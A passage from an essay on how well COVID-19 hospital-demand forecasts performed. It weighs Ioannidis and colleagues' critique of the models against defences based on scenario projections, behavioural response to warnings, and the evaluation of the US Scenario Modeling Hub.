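Suppose the number of patients grows by 5% a day until it reaches 1,000 and then stays there. Two weeks before the peak, the hospital has 505 patients. A model that extends the trend forecasts 1,000 for the day of the peak, which is correct, while the baseline, which assumes no change, is 49% too low. On the day of the peak, the model forecasts 1,980 patients for two weeks later, almost double the true number, and the baseline is exactly right. A model's average score therefore depends on how many turning points the test includes.

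The Dutch forecasts had this problem on a small scale. When the number of ward patients in Leiden suddenly rose in mid-May 2020, the one-day forecast adjusted the next day, but the five-day forecast took five days. *Forecasting local hospital bed demand for COVID-19 using on-request simulations* (Kociurzynski, D'Ambrosio and colleagues, 2023) also found that ICU bed forecasts for German university hospitals were less accurate at turning points. Forecasts based on cases from the hospital's own catchment area were better than those based on state or national data. Local data can show that an outbreak has turned in one city while the national curve is still rising, but they can't show the turn in advance.

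### Did forecasting fail?

In *Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed*, Ioannidis, Cripps and Tanner (2020) argued that forecasts of hospital demand had been both inaccurate and harmful. All three also worked on the New York study with Chin. They wrote that most hospitals kept largely empty wards for a surge that never came, while heart patients stayed away and cancer treatment was delayed. They blamed poor data, the assumption that everyone mixes evenly, sensitivity to small errors, groupthink and a tendency to publicize extreme results. They also cited earlier failures, including a forecast of 3,100 to 65,000 British deaths from swine flu in 2009, when 457 people died.

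Ioannidis and colleagues give some strong evidence that forecasts failed. The Massachusetts General Hospital model projected more than 23,000 deaths within a month of Georgia's reopening, about 26 times the actual 896. Other examples are weaker. The first version of their paper compared a projection of 15,500 hospital beds for Tennessee with a figure of 1,232, which it described as "what happened" but which was the same model's revised projection. A forecast that falls by 92% within days is useless for planning, but the revision doesn't show how many beds were actually needed. For California, they compared a projection of 1.2 million hospital patients over the whole epidemic with the share of beds in use in mid-April. The longer version of the paper says modellers expected New York to need 140,000 ICU beds, but that figure was for all hospital beds.

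Their examples are also nearly all overestimates. But IHME's forecast of American deaths in April was far too low, and Dautel and colleagues found that most hospital models underestimated the autumn peaks, so fear of a catastrophe can't explain all the errors.

A common reply to criticism of the models is that critics treat scenario projections as forecasts. *MATHEMATICAL MODELS FOR COVID-19 PANDEMIC* notes that the huge projected death tolls came from calculations that assumed no intervention, which modellers used as a worst case. This is a good defence of Report 9, but not of IHME, which published forecasts and assumed that states would close down. Modellers share some of the blame for the confusion. *Supporting COVID-19 policy-making with a predictive epidemiological multi-model warning system* says that its three teams published only short-term forecasts because they thought policymakers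 would struggle to tell forecasts from scenario projections.

Another reply is that a warning can lead people to prevent what it predicts. *A note on the effects of epidemic forecasts on epidemic dynamics* argues that Britain and the United States took significant national action only after Imperial published its projections, and that the epidemic then diverged from the worst case. Ioannidis and colleagues had already rejected this reasoning, writing that it would be the "worst nightmare" if scientists credited harsh measures with the whole difference between prediction and outcome.

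Sweden is a useful test because it had no general lockdown. According to *Predictions, Uncertainty, and Collective Epistemic Work*, a Swedish team predicted 96,000 deaths by 1 July 2020, but 5,689 people died. Swedes kept their distance voluntarily, so the warning may have had some effect, but a 17-fold error suggests the model was also wrong about the epidemic or about how people behave without orders.

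People may change their behaviour in response to a projection, which can explain why a projection for May was too high. But such changes come too late to affect the next week's admissions, so they can't explain why IHME was wrong about New York's ICUs one day ahead, or why COVID Act Now overestimated the number of patients already in hospital.

The dispute was also about how much precaution was justified. Nassim Taleb, in an essay discussed in *(Some) forecasting for COVID-19 has failed* (2020), objected to single-number forecasts for events whose rare extremes cause most of the damage. He compared precautions to fire insurance, which people buy before they have evidence of a fire. Ioannidis and colleagues answered that a long lockdown was like insurance that costs more than the house. They had accepted a short lockdown in March, when the possible death toll was still unknown, so the two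 sides disagreed mainly about how quickly to relax precautions as better data arrived. For a hospital, the equivalent question is how long to keep beds empty. Tennessee's hospitals expected to lose $3.5 billion in revenue by the end of June.

If modellers can attribute every overestimate to a change in behaviour, nobody can show that a model was wrong. The US Scenario Modeling Hub, which combines projections months ahead, avoids this problem by recording its assumptions and later checking how closely reality followed them. *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* found that its scenarios stayed close to reality for 22 weeks on average, until unexpected variants invalidated them. While the assumptions held, the combined projection was more reliable than any single model, and its intervals contained close to the intended share of outcomes. This record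 begins after 2020, when modellers had hospital data and a year's experience, so it doesn't show that the projections from spring 2020 were accurate, but it is evidence against the claim that epidemic forecasting as a whole has failed.
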